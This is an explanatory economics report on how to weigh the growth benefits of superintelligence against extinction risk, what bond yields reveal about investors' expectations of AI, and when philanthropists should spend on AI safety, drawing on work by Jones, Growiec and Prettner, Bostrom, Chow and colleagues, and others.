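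At θ = 1, a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, as they say. At θ = 1.5, their own results show the opposite over most of the range. With 30% growth, the acceptable risk falls from 0.28% at ρ = 3% to 0.08% at ρ = 0.2%, for the same reason as in the break-even calculation.

They also ask how much people would pay to remove the danger if nobody could stop AI development. They use only θ = 1 here, because at higher values people would pay almost everything. With ρ at 3% and growth at 30%, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They would give up about 25% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later.

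Paying 87.5% of income every year would leave people with an eighth of an income that grows by 30% a year. They would be back at their original consumption within seven years and would grow richer without limit afterwards. The figure therefore applies to an extremely rich society and can't serve as a budget for governments before superintelligence arrives. Growiec and Prettner are surely right, though, that actual spending is tiny by comparison. They cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

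Growiec and Prettner warn that they use θ to describe three different things: how willing people are to let their consumption vary from year to year, how willing they are to take risks with it, and how willing humanity is to risk extinction. Someone might save carefully to keep her consumption steady and still enjoy gambling. For later work, Growiec and Prettner suggest using existing utility functions that separate saving from risk-taking. Those functions would still leave open whether either attitude shows how a whole species should treat its own survival, because a person can accept danger to herself knowing that her children will live on, while extinction would leave no survivors.

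### Where to put zero

Utility functions compare levels of consumption but don't by themselves determine how bad death is. To weigh growth against extinction, an economist has to choose the level of consumption at which life is no better than no life at all. Growiec and Prettner put it at bare subsistence. They say the planner starts with today's consumption, which their results imply is about 47,000 times subsistence. An average American consumes close to $47,000 a year, which would put subsistence at about a dollar a year.

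This choice greatly affects the result. The table repeats the break-even calculation for three starting points, with ρ at 2% and growth of 1.75% or 25%. In the last row, the starting point varies with θ so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

| Consumption at the start | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times subsistence | 75% | 13% | 2.3% |
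| 47,000 times subsistence | 50% | 0.26% | 0.001% |
| A year of life is worth six years of consumption | 63% | 14% | 6.6% |

If starting consumption is 47,000 times subsistence, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption at θ = 1.5 and 47,000 years at θ = 2. No one behaves as if life were worth that much, since people drive cars and take dangerous jobs for higher pay. If starting consumption is 20 times subsistence, a year of life at θ = 1.5 is worth about seven years of consumption, which is close to Jones's figure. In Growiec and Prettner's main case, an immediate extinction risk of about 14% would then be acceptable, instead of 0.28%, and so would certain extinction after 67 years, instead of 196.

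Their conclusion that almost no risk is acceptable therefore depends on more than a realistic θ. At any of these starting points, the planner still accepts far more risk at θ = 1 than at θ = 2. But with θ above 1 and an ordinary value of life, the acceptable risk is between a few percent and 15%, and several of the p(doom) estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect are in or near that range.

The other thing that counts as zero is the catastrophe itself. One reader of Ord's post objected that most existential risk comes from an AI or a group with bad aims taking control, and not from extinction. If such a catastrophe is worth X instead of zero, the break-even risk becomes

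p* = (W_A − W₀)/(W_A − X).

At θ = 2 and 20 times subsistence, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 2.3%. It is 4.5% for a disempowerment that leaves people with half the welfare they would have had without AI. It falls to 1.2% for a future in which welfare is as far below zero as it would have been above zero without AI, so a planner who feared mass suffering more than extinction would have to be more cautious.

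### How much to spend on safety

Deciding how much to spend on safety is easier than deciding whether to build superintelligence, because it doesn't require comparing the present with unimaginable wealth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) again values a life at $10 million. At that value, a 1% chance of death is equivalent to losing $100,000, more than a year's output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a death rate of about 0.3%.

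The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, extinction has a 1% probability and would happen in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. By his approximation, the first dollar spent yields about $3 of expected benefit. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk were 0.1%, the first dollar would yield about 30 cents, so the best plan would be to spend nothing.

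Since nobody knows the right numbers, Jones ran ten million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the extinction risk and $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life. Spending at least 1% of output a year was justified in 65% of the simulations, and the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it.

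These figures exclude people not yet born. In the main case, counting future people equal in number to the present population raises the best amount to spend from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. The most uncertain input is how effective the spending would be, which Jones had no data to estimate. A government could begin to find out by spending much less than 1% of output and measuring the results.

Jones values extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Many people think it is worse, as he acknowledged in his earlier paper, but governments don't act as if it were. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, assumed that about $3 billion of American spending on asteroid defence had halved the risk of a collision fatal to the United States or a large part of it. Over ten years, this would mean that the government valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's benchmark for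 the same period.

Voters don't seem to object to asteroid defence. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans thought it should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% opposed it. She suggests that people may find it hard to judge whether spending on a very unlikely disaster is adequate. Spending on AI risk would be even harder to judge, because nobody can calculate the probability of an AI takeover the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

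### Whose willingness to take risks counts?

Poor people have more to gain from growth, so they might reasonably accept more risk. In Jones's simplest model with θ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone with average American consumption would stop using AI after four and a half years. Someone with half as much would continue for about eleven years, at a total risk of 11%, while someone with twice as much would never start. Because the same catastrophe would kill all three, they would have to share one stopping date, and at least two of them would consider it wrong.

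This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would share the danger without receiving the benefit that made it worthwhile.

Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. Competition could also push them into a gamble they would refuse if they could trust their rivals to refuse it too. A low θ, which permits the most risk, may therefore describe the people who decide better than it describes the population at risk.

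### People now alive and people not yet born

The case for accepting a high risk is strongest for someone who considers only people already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. Unless medicine improves far beyond its present state, everyone alive today will die, most of them within decades. Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date for superintelligence earlier still.

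In the simplest of Bostrom's models, building superintelligence raises life expectancy even if the risk of catastrophe is 97%. If the average person has forty years left, survivors would have to live about 1,330 years to make up for that risk. But each extra year may add less value than the last, as with extra consumption. If the value of a life rises only with the square root of its length, the same 1,330 years would justify a risk of 83%. If no life, however long, could be worth more than twice as much as forty years, the acceptable risk could never exceed 50%. Bostrom's more detailed models allow for this diminishing value, as well as for impatience, better quality of life and progress in safety.

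The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the people whose lives the argument is supposed to extend, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Other critics think the calculation will encourage people to go faster even though it leaves out most moral and practical problems. They add that ordinary people care about more than their own lifespan, and want their children to be happy and the world to continue.

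In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim considering only existing people is the correct moral view. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately. He also agreed that the calculation omits people's wishes for their children and for the world. This omission is a serious gap even on his own terms, because a parent who would accept a 50% risk of death for the chance of a very long life might refuse that risk for her daughter.

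Anyone who gives equal weight to people not yet born will put safety far ahead of speed, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*. Even if superintelligence is delayed by a century, better medical treatments will probably exist by the time those people need them, but people who are eighty today would lose their only chance at such treatments.

Bostrom's practical advice is less extreme than one might expect from the 97%. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan in many of his models is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Pausing then would let developers test the system they intend to use, but it is also when a company or country would have the most to gain by being the first to end the pause.

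## What interest rates and saving reveal about expected outcomes

Someone who buys a thirty-year bond gives up spending now to spend three decades later, which is much the same decision as saving for life after superintelligence. Investors make this decision with trillions of dollars. If they expected either abundance or extinction within thirty years, the interest rates they demand on these bonds should reflect it.

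### Why abundance and extinction should both raise rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post in January 2023, later developed into an academic paper, that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect abundance or extinction soon. People who expect either have little reason to save, and those who expect abundance may even want to borrow to enjoy some of the wealth early, so fewer people want to lend.

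The Ramsey equation, r = ρ + h + θg, gives the size of the effect. The table assumes a pure time preference (ρ) of 1% and logarithmic utility (θ = 1).

| Expected future | Growth (g) | Extinction hazard (h) | Real interest rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 0% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with a high risk of extinction | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Actual rates were far lower. At the end of 2022, ten-year and thirty-year US government bonds both had real yields of 1.6%, and no real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had exceeded 5%. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. At that rate, an investment loses about 70% of its purchasing power over fifty years.

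According to Chow and colleagues, investors may be right that transformative AI is unlikely within thirty to fifty years, in which case other people should also expect it later. If investors are wrong, anyone who recognizes the mistake can borrow cheaply or bet that rates will rise. Chow and colleagues roughly estimate that traders could make at least $1 trillion from such a mistake in the US Treasury market alone.

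### How closely rates follow growth

The argument depends on interest rates rising when people expect faster growth, and economists had found only weak support for this. Chow and colleagues attribute the weak support to poor measurement. Most earlier researchers took the yields on ordinary bonds and subtracted an estimate of inflation based on past inflation, which can be badly wrong when inflation is changing fast. In the November 2023 version of their paper, Chow and colleagues instead use inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries.

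In data from inflation-linked bonds, one extra percentage point of expected growth goes with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. With ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, which cover many more countries, the figure is only 0.2 points. The paper treats comparisons of changes over time as more reliable than comparisons of levels, and these give an average of 0.53 points. If that relationship held during a growth explosion, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points, which is roughly half the increase in the table but still obvious.

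That is a long way to extrapolate, because most of the evidence comes from tiny changes in expected growth. To limit the effect of outliers, Chow and colleagues left out cases where the ten-year growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explain at most 10% of the variation in rate changes. They write that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, but in that version they were still working on the test meant to establish this, which uses patent announcements. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds that medium-term real rates are higher where expected growth and later actual growth are higher.

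### Do people save less when they expect to die?

There is almost no direct evidence on extinction, so Chow and colleagues look at people who learned something about their own chances of survival. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, and people who could get it saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, people who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers told them they would probably live longer. Americans who are pessimistic about their own survival save less, even after researchers account for income and attitudes to risk.

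People also tend to get more education when they expect to live longer. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each extra year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by 3%.

These results support the claim that people invest less when they expect less time to benefit. But the people studied faced a personal, well-documented danger, while most investors have only heard experts disagree about AI. The studies may understate the effect of expecting extinction in one respect, because someone who expects only her own death can still save for her children.

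The evidence on nuclear war is more confusing. In their January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues report that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less during the Cold War. In the November 2023 paper, they report the opposite for the United States, citing a 1990 survey of 431 people and the history of the private saving rate. In the same passage, they mention a comparison of 19 countries in the 1980s, in which countries with more fear of nuclear war saved less. Even if the results were consistent, we would learn little from them about extinction, because someone who expects to survive a war in poverty has a good reason to save.

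### Reading a yield when the future is uncertain

The 31% rate applies only if everyone is sure of explosive growth. Investors who think it is only possible would demand a much lower rate, because the bond keeps its value in futures without such growth.

Consider a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, and suppose that the payment is worth nothing to its owner if either extinction or post-scarcity arrives first. If q is the combined probability of these two outcomes, investors will pay only 1 − q times the ordinary price. The yield therefore rises by −ln(1 − q)/30. Starting from the 3% that goes with ordinary growth, this gives:

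| Chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years | Real yield on a thirty-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.7% |

Even a 50% chance that money will be useless within thirty years adds about 2.3 percentage points to the yield on a thirty-year bond. The effects of smaller risks are hard to distinguish from ordinary market movements. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, that risk would add less than 0.1 points to the yield on a bond maturing that year. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of an extreme outcome soon, but investors could still believe there is a 5% or 10% chance of one.

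The yield also depends only on q, the combined probability of extinction and post-scarcity, so investors who expect a 25% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of post-scarcity would pay the same price as investors who expect the reverse.

The chance of an intermediate outcome can offset the effect of both extremes on a bond's yield. Suppose investors expect a 20% chance of post-scarcity, a 10% chance of extinction, a 60% chance of ordinary growth, and a 10% chance that AI leaves them consuming a quarter of what they would under ordinary growth. At θ = 1, the bond's payment is worth four times as much to them if they are impoverished as it is under ordinary growth. If the payment is worth nothing under post-scarcity or extinction, the bond's value relative to its ordinary price is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1. The yield is therefore still 3%, although these investors see a 40% chance that AI will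 transform or end their lives.

Comparing yields on bonds of different maturities reveals more about when investors expect an extreme outcome than about which outcome they expect. If they see a 30% chance of an extreme outcome, and only between ten and twenty years from now, the ten-year yield stays at 3%, while the twenty-year yield rises to 4.8% and the thirty-year yield to 4.2%. A hump like this would suggest when investors expect the danger or abundance, provided nothing else caused it.

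Real yields often change for reasons other than expectations about AI. The US thirty-year real yield was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% by December, mainly because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to fight inflation. By the formula above, a rise of 1.6 points would correspond to a 38% chance of an extreme outcome. Ageing populations, longer retirements and changes in how easily investors can trade inflation-linked bonds also affect yields. Anyone who compares today's yield with the 1.6% at the end of 2022 has to account for all of these before attributing the difference to AI.

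Under some departures from the basic theory, expecting rapid growth would not raise interest rates, but expecting extinction still would. If people care only about being richer than others, growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if new goods keep an extra dollar as useful as ever. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". A boom that makes existing goods cheap could have a very different effect on saving from one that offers longer lives to anyone who can pay.

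The opposite problem arises if investors plan only for futures in which they survive. Some critics of Chow and colleagues think sensible people do this, just as a losing card player assumes that the cards she needs are still to come. In the last row of the first table, such investors would demand 3% instead of 8% because they would ignore the extinction hazard. Ignoring it is a mistake for someone who cares about her own spending, but professional investors could still behave roughly this way, because a fund manager who bets correctly on extinction gets no bonus or new clients for it.

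### Why share prices are harder to read

The share price of a company such as Nvidia, which makes AI chips, is more directly connected to AI than interest rates are, but it is an ambiguous guide to what investors expect. Extinction would make the shares worthless, while success might make them extremely valuable, so a moderate price could mean either that investors expect AI to have modest effects or that their strong hopes and fears offset each other.

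Success might not benefit shareholders either. AI companies could limit their profits or promise to give some of them away, and a government could nationalise a company that became too powerful. The winner might also be a private company whose shares are not in any index.

Even widely shared growth can lower share prices, because interest rates rise with it. If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption forever, a share costs 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend, which the Ramsey equation turns into

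1/(ρ + h + (θ − 1)g).

With ρ at 1%, no extinction risk and θ at 2, a share costs about 33 times its dividend when growth is 2%, but only about 3 times when growth is 30%. A crash in share prices could therefore mean that investors had come to expect much faster growth. If θ is 1 instead, the price is 100 times the dividend whatever the growth rate.

High prices for AI companies are also ambiguous, because they may partly reflect fear. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear that AI will take away their income and who can't buy stakes in private AI projects. They pay extra for the AI shares they can buy, because those shares would pay out like insurance if the investors lost that income. AI agents generated all of the paper except its preface, so the model is best treated as a possibility for others to check.

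### Saving to own a share of AI labour

Chow and colleagues assume that expecting AI makes people want to save less. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) studies a reason to save more. In its model, income that used to go to workers goes to whoever controls the AI systems that replace them. Each household's share of this AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so households compete to be wealthy at that moment.

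If future shares of AI labour depend on wealth, households compete for them by saving more, which raises interest rates even though more saving normally lowers them. In baseline scenarios where shares are proportional to wealth, one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The return on productive capital falls below the interest rate because households accept lower earnings from machines and buildings in exchange for a larger share of AI labour later.

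The interest rate can be higher than the rent on capital. As an invented example, suppose capital earns 4% a year in rent, and the claim it gives on future AI labour is worth another 8% a year to its owner. Anyone who lends money instead of holding capital gives up both, so she will want about 12% interest. Capital is still worth buying at that interest rate, even though its rent is only 4%, because the claim makes up the difference.

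If Maresca is right, interest rates could be high because households expect to compete for AI labour, with latecomers getting little, even if most people don't expect to be rich or dead. The gap between the interest rate and the rent on capital would help distinguish the two explanations, because the simple version of Chow and colleagues' argument does not explain such a gap. But Maresca's result requires people to believe that present wealth will determine who gets AI labour. If they expect governments to share it out equally, the extra motive to save disappears.

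### Bond yields when new AI models appear

Another way to separate AI's effect on bonds from other influences is to look at how bonds respond to AI news. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

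To judge whether this was chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many in each year as there were real releases, and measured how yields moved around them. In a window of fifteen trading days on each side of a release, movements as large as the real ones would arise by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds at once. A different test, which kept the release dates fixed and shifted the bond data in time, gave 8%. With thirty trading days on each side, the figures were 13% and 15%, too high to rule out chance with any confidence.

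Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that counted as good news about the speed of progress, meaning that the median forecast date for general AI on Metaculus moved closer around that time. For these releases, the probability of a chance result was below 1% in the random-date test with the shorter window. Yields didn't change significantly around the 13 disappointing releases.

The 2025 version by Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, so the sixteen release dates in 2025 are partly a test on new data. Yields again fell around the encouraging releases, though the estimate for that year alone is imprecise because it rests on so few dates. Removing any one date from the full sample makes little difference, but removing two or three particular dates can make the result statistically insignificant, without changing its direction.

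There are still reasons for caution. Yields usually began to fall ten to fifteen trading days before a release, so traders would have to have learned something early. That is possible, because outside testers often get access before the public does. But neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved clearly around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi rightly point out that share prices respond to changes in both expected profits and discount rates, so the missing reaction doesn't refute their result, although a clear one would have made it more convincing.

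### Why would good news lower yields?

The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument suggests. In a simple model with θ = 2, investors would have responded to the average release by lowering their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or both by smaller amounts.

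These numbers are implausibly large when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 points, so it must have started at 2.9% or higher. A 2.9% yearly probability implies a 58% chance of extinction or post-scarcity over thirty years. Investors who believed this at the end of 2022 would be very unlikely to have accepted a real yield of 1.6%, unless news between releases was raising these expectations or something else was keeping yields very low.

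Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether a changing probability of extreme outcomes could fully explain the bond price changes around the releases. Ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds are both useless to their owners after extinction or in a post-scarcity economy. If such outcomes become less likely, both prices rise by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, so something else must have changed too, perhaps long-run expectations of inflation.

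Inequality may be one factor that changes how expectations of AI affect interest rates. Chow and colleagues had argued that it would not matter much, because the wealthy have the most influence on prices and growth of 30% would almost certainly benefit the whole economy. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, Maresca reaches a different conclusion because different households own different assets. If AI enriches shareholders while the people who buy safe bonds lose income, the bond buyers want to save more and yields fall. In this model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%, while bond yields of every length fall slightly. In another of Maresca's models, the approach of transformative AI raises rates to 10–16%.

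The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests a more optimistic explanation for lower interest rates, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss it too. If AI makes rich people richer, and the rich save a larger share of what they have, the extra savings lower interest rates even though everyone expects to consume more.

Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), question whether lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth. They propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, but it didn't clearly do so. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* still gives better public finances, along with precautionary saving, as a reason AI might lower rates for some years before it raises long-run growth. PIMCO is a large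 bond investor and benefits when yields fall, but its view matters because investors like it set bond prices.

The effect may also depend on whether a model is open or closed. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also studied open models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields rose around the release of open models and fell around the release of closed ones, so the total effect of AI news on yields may be smaller than the effect of closed releases alone. One possible explanation, which would fit Maresca's account, is that open models spread the gains widely while closed ones concentrate them. But Andrews and Farboodi's results stayed similar when they added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

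AI could also push real interest rates up. The economist Tyler Cowen, one of the few to make a firm forecast, predicts that it will do so for a considerable period. Companies that expect AI to be profitable will want to borrow to build data centres, which could raise rates even if nobody expected extinction or abundance. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Wachter and Wachter that infers high expected growth, with great uncertainty, from how much the big technology companies are investing. The managers of those companies may simply be more optimistic than the people who buy government bonds.

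Because the results of the bond studies have so many possible explanations, they show only that investors probably respond to AI news in ways that go beyond the technology industry. They don't establish whether those investors have become more hopeful or more afraid.

### Can believers correct the market?

If some investors know that transformative AI is close, they should be able to profit by betting on higher interest rates, and their bets should push rates up. For example, an investor could borrow a thirty-year bond and sell it when its real yield is 1.6%. If the yield then jumped to 4.6%, the bond would lose 59% of its value, and she could buy it back at the lower price and keep the difference.

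But she earns this money only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. If extinction comes without warning, yields may never rise. If post-scarcity arrives first, she will barely need the money. She may also have to wait many years, and if yields fall in the meantime, her lender can demand more collateral and force her to give up the trade. So she needs to be right about when other investors will be convinced, as well as about AI.

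Believers also need to own a large share of wealth to move interest rates much. Chow and colleagues suggest as a rough rule that asset prices reflect the average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose that investors with 5% of all wealth are certain of an extreme outcome within thirty years, and that everyone else thinks it impossible. By this rule, the thirty-year yield would rise by only 0.17 percentage points. To raise it by a full point, the believers would have to own about 26% of all wealth.

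Some wealthy people in the technology industry expect explosive growth. The Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (31 March 2026) discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates. Many of the people who expect this growth hold most of their wealth in AI companies and would have to sell some of it to bet against bonds. They may see no reason to sell if they expect those companies to grow enormously.

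## Whether donors should spend before or after superintelligence

A donor who expects superintelligence faces a different choice from someone saving for retirement. Her money is for other people, so its marginal value falls more slowly as the amount grows. A retired worker gains little from a tenth holiday, but a charity that has vaccinated a thousand children can usually vaccinate another thousand at about the same cost. She can also spend money to change which outcome occurs, for instance by funding research that makes an AI takeover less likely.

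The formula for V, the value of a saved unit, needs another term for this:

V = Σ p_s R_s w_s + Σ Δp_s U_s

Δp_s is the change in the probability of outcome s from spending the saved unit, and U_s is the total value of that outcome, in the same units as w. The donor can spend each dollar only once, so it counts in the second sum if she spends it while the outcome is still undecided and in the first if she keeps it until afterwards.

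Money can change the probabilities today as well, so a saved unit now has to beat the best present use, which may be worth much more than 1. Suppose that the future is worth U if things go well and nothing otherwise, and that a unit spent now raises the chance of success by e₀. If the donor waits for the transition to superintelligence, she will have R units, each of which raises the chance by e₁. Let k be the probability that she still controls the money then and can spend it in time. Waiting is better if

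k × R × e₁ > e₀.

U drops out because it multiplies both sides. An enormous future is a reason to prefer prevention to other kinds of charity, but it doesn't help a donor decide when to pay for it. If her money grows tenfold and k is 70%, she should wait if a dollar spent during the transition would reduce the risk by more than one-seventh as much as a dollar spent now.

### The older case for patience

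Before AI dominated this debate, Trammell was the best-known advocate of "patient philanthropy", which means investing a charitable fund for decades or centuries before spending it. In the interview *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he argued that the money would grow and that later donors would know better how to use it. He accepted that investments can fail and values can change, but thought the benefits of waiting outweighed these risks.

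He also had a less obvious argument about other donors. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) models two donors who fund the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the impatient donor pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later.

A patient donor can do better by saving everything for later when another donor is impatient. Suppose there are two periods, money earns no return, and the good done in each period rises with the logarithm of total spending in that period. An impatient donor has $70 million and counts the second period a quarter as much as the first. A patient donor has $30 million and counts them equally. If the patient donor gives $15 million in each period, the impatient donor will give $65 million in the first and $5 million in the second. The totals will be $80 million and $20 million,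 which is the split the impatient donor would choose if she controlled all the money. If the patient donor saves everything for the second period, the impatient donor will spend all of hers in the first. The totals will then be $70 million and $30 million, which the patient donor prefers.

Trammell applies this to American donor-advised funds, which hold money that people have already set aside for charity. In 2021, some senators proposed making these funds pay out faster. He calculates that when impatient donors control most of the money for a cause, such a rule is almost as bad for a small, very patient donor as confiscation would be.

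The same paper has a formula for somebody who funds a cause alone. In this report's notation, the best share of the fund to spend each year is

r − (r − δ)/θ,

where r is the investment return and δ is the donor's yearly discount rate. At θ = 1 the share is simply δ, whatever the return. A donor with a δ of 0.2% should spend 0.2% of her fund a year. If she also thinks there is a 10% chance each year that superintelligence will arrive and make her money useless, δ is 10.2%, and so is the share she should spend. Patience therefore made sense for someone who expected centuries of ordinary history, and much less sense for someone who expected AI to end her chance to help within a decade or two.

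### Faster spending on AI safety

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruists, people who try to do the most good per dollar, have set aside for reducing AI risk. She starts with $4 billion and can buy research on how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, or influence over the people who build it. Whatever she doesn't spend grows by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% within ten years.

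As the donor's stock of research and influence grows, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model also uses a forecast of when AGI will arrive, an estimate of how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and a discount rate for other disasters, which Cook and Corlouer set at 2% a year. The table gives the model's average recommended annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund.

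| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

At the time, the actual rate was at most 3%. The bottom row varies most, probably because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and there is plenty of time, donors do better to save until they have enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is only eight years away, money left over when it arrives will be wasted.

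In an earlier model, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the recommended spending rate was only about 3% a year near the expected date of AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reports that the best rate stayed below 5% even with an aggressive timeline. One important difference is that donors in the earlier model can do good with money left after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance of success. The choice of model therefore partly assumes an answer to whether wealth will be useful after AGI.

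Readers in the forum discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought a 2% annual risk of non-AI disasters was far too high. They also found it odd that the heaviest spending came after the most likely date for AGI. The model allows for a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI that lets the funder spend quickly, and this greatly improved the results. But the size of the improvement deserves little weight because it depended partly on whether the model counted money in dollars or millions of dollars.

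The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation Cook and Corlouer named as a leading funder, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published in October 2022. More than half of the period in the table has passed. AI systems can now do some of the research that the model assumed people would do, and potential donors have far more than $4 billion.

The model still gives a useful indication of what extra wealth might achieve. If the funder starts with ten times as much money, her success score rises from 0.32 to 0.67, so even a tenfold return might only roughly double what she achieves.

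### The case for waiting until the intelligence explosion

MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson expect much larger returns than the 2022 model did. In a 2026 podcast, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that large donors should keep most of their money until the intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. They think it plausible that investments will grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and that markets haven't yet taken this into account.

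Some argue, against donors who treat AGI as a deadline, that the best time to spend is during the intelligence explosion, when the important decisions are still open and money can buy much more. Today, a charity that receives $100 million may need years to find good staff. Once AI can fully replace human researchers, the charity could buy the same work directly from a computing company. If a year of research then cost $2,000 instead of $200,000, and a donor's fund had grown tenfold, she could pay for 1,000 times as much research as today.

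Large institutions would also adapt slowly, which could create what MacAskill and Davidson call "crazy philanthropic bargains". A foundation might pay for AI systems to design a vaccine while health ministries were still budgeting for human researchers' salaries. MacAskill and Davidson also suggest using AI labour to improve computer security, defences against biological attack and the understanding of how AI systems work. A donor could pay for progress in population ethics, which has few researchers and needs no laboratory.

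They worry that new donors could crowd out old ones, a flood of money could attract fraudsters, and a richer world might have fewer good opportunities left. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because someone with $10,000 can give it all to the best project available today without making the next dollar any less useful. MacAskill also worries that good philanthropy depends on real-world lessons that have to be learned one after another. A foundation might need to make grants and wait two years to see which ones failed, and more AI researchers couldn't shorten that wait.

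### Manifund's reply

Manifund, a platform that distributes donors' money as grants, responded to a draft of MacAskill's argument in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to Manifund, the draft suggests that a large donor might give away 5% of her current budget by the end of 2029. Manifund recommends giving 30–50% by then. Ignoring investment growth, that is 10–18% a year rather than about 1.5%.

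Manifund would benefit from faster giving, and one of its suggestions is to give $100 million to its own grant programme. Forethought also raises money from donors, and its *Research on how to navigate the transition* is a fundraising appeal on Manifund's site.

Manifund's main argument is that a donor who waits will provide a smaller share of the funding, because other donors will have much more to give. Suppose that a donor gives $1 billion this year, which is half of all the relevant funding. If she waits, her money grows tenfold to $10 billion. But many future donors hold shares in AI companies that they can't yet sell. Manifund supposes that these donors will eventually give $100 billion a year at today's share prices. That amount would also grow tenfold, to $1 trillion, so the first donor's share would fall from 50% to about 1%.

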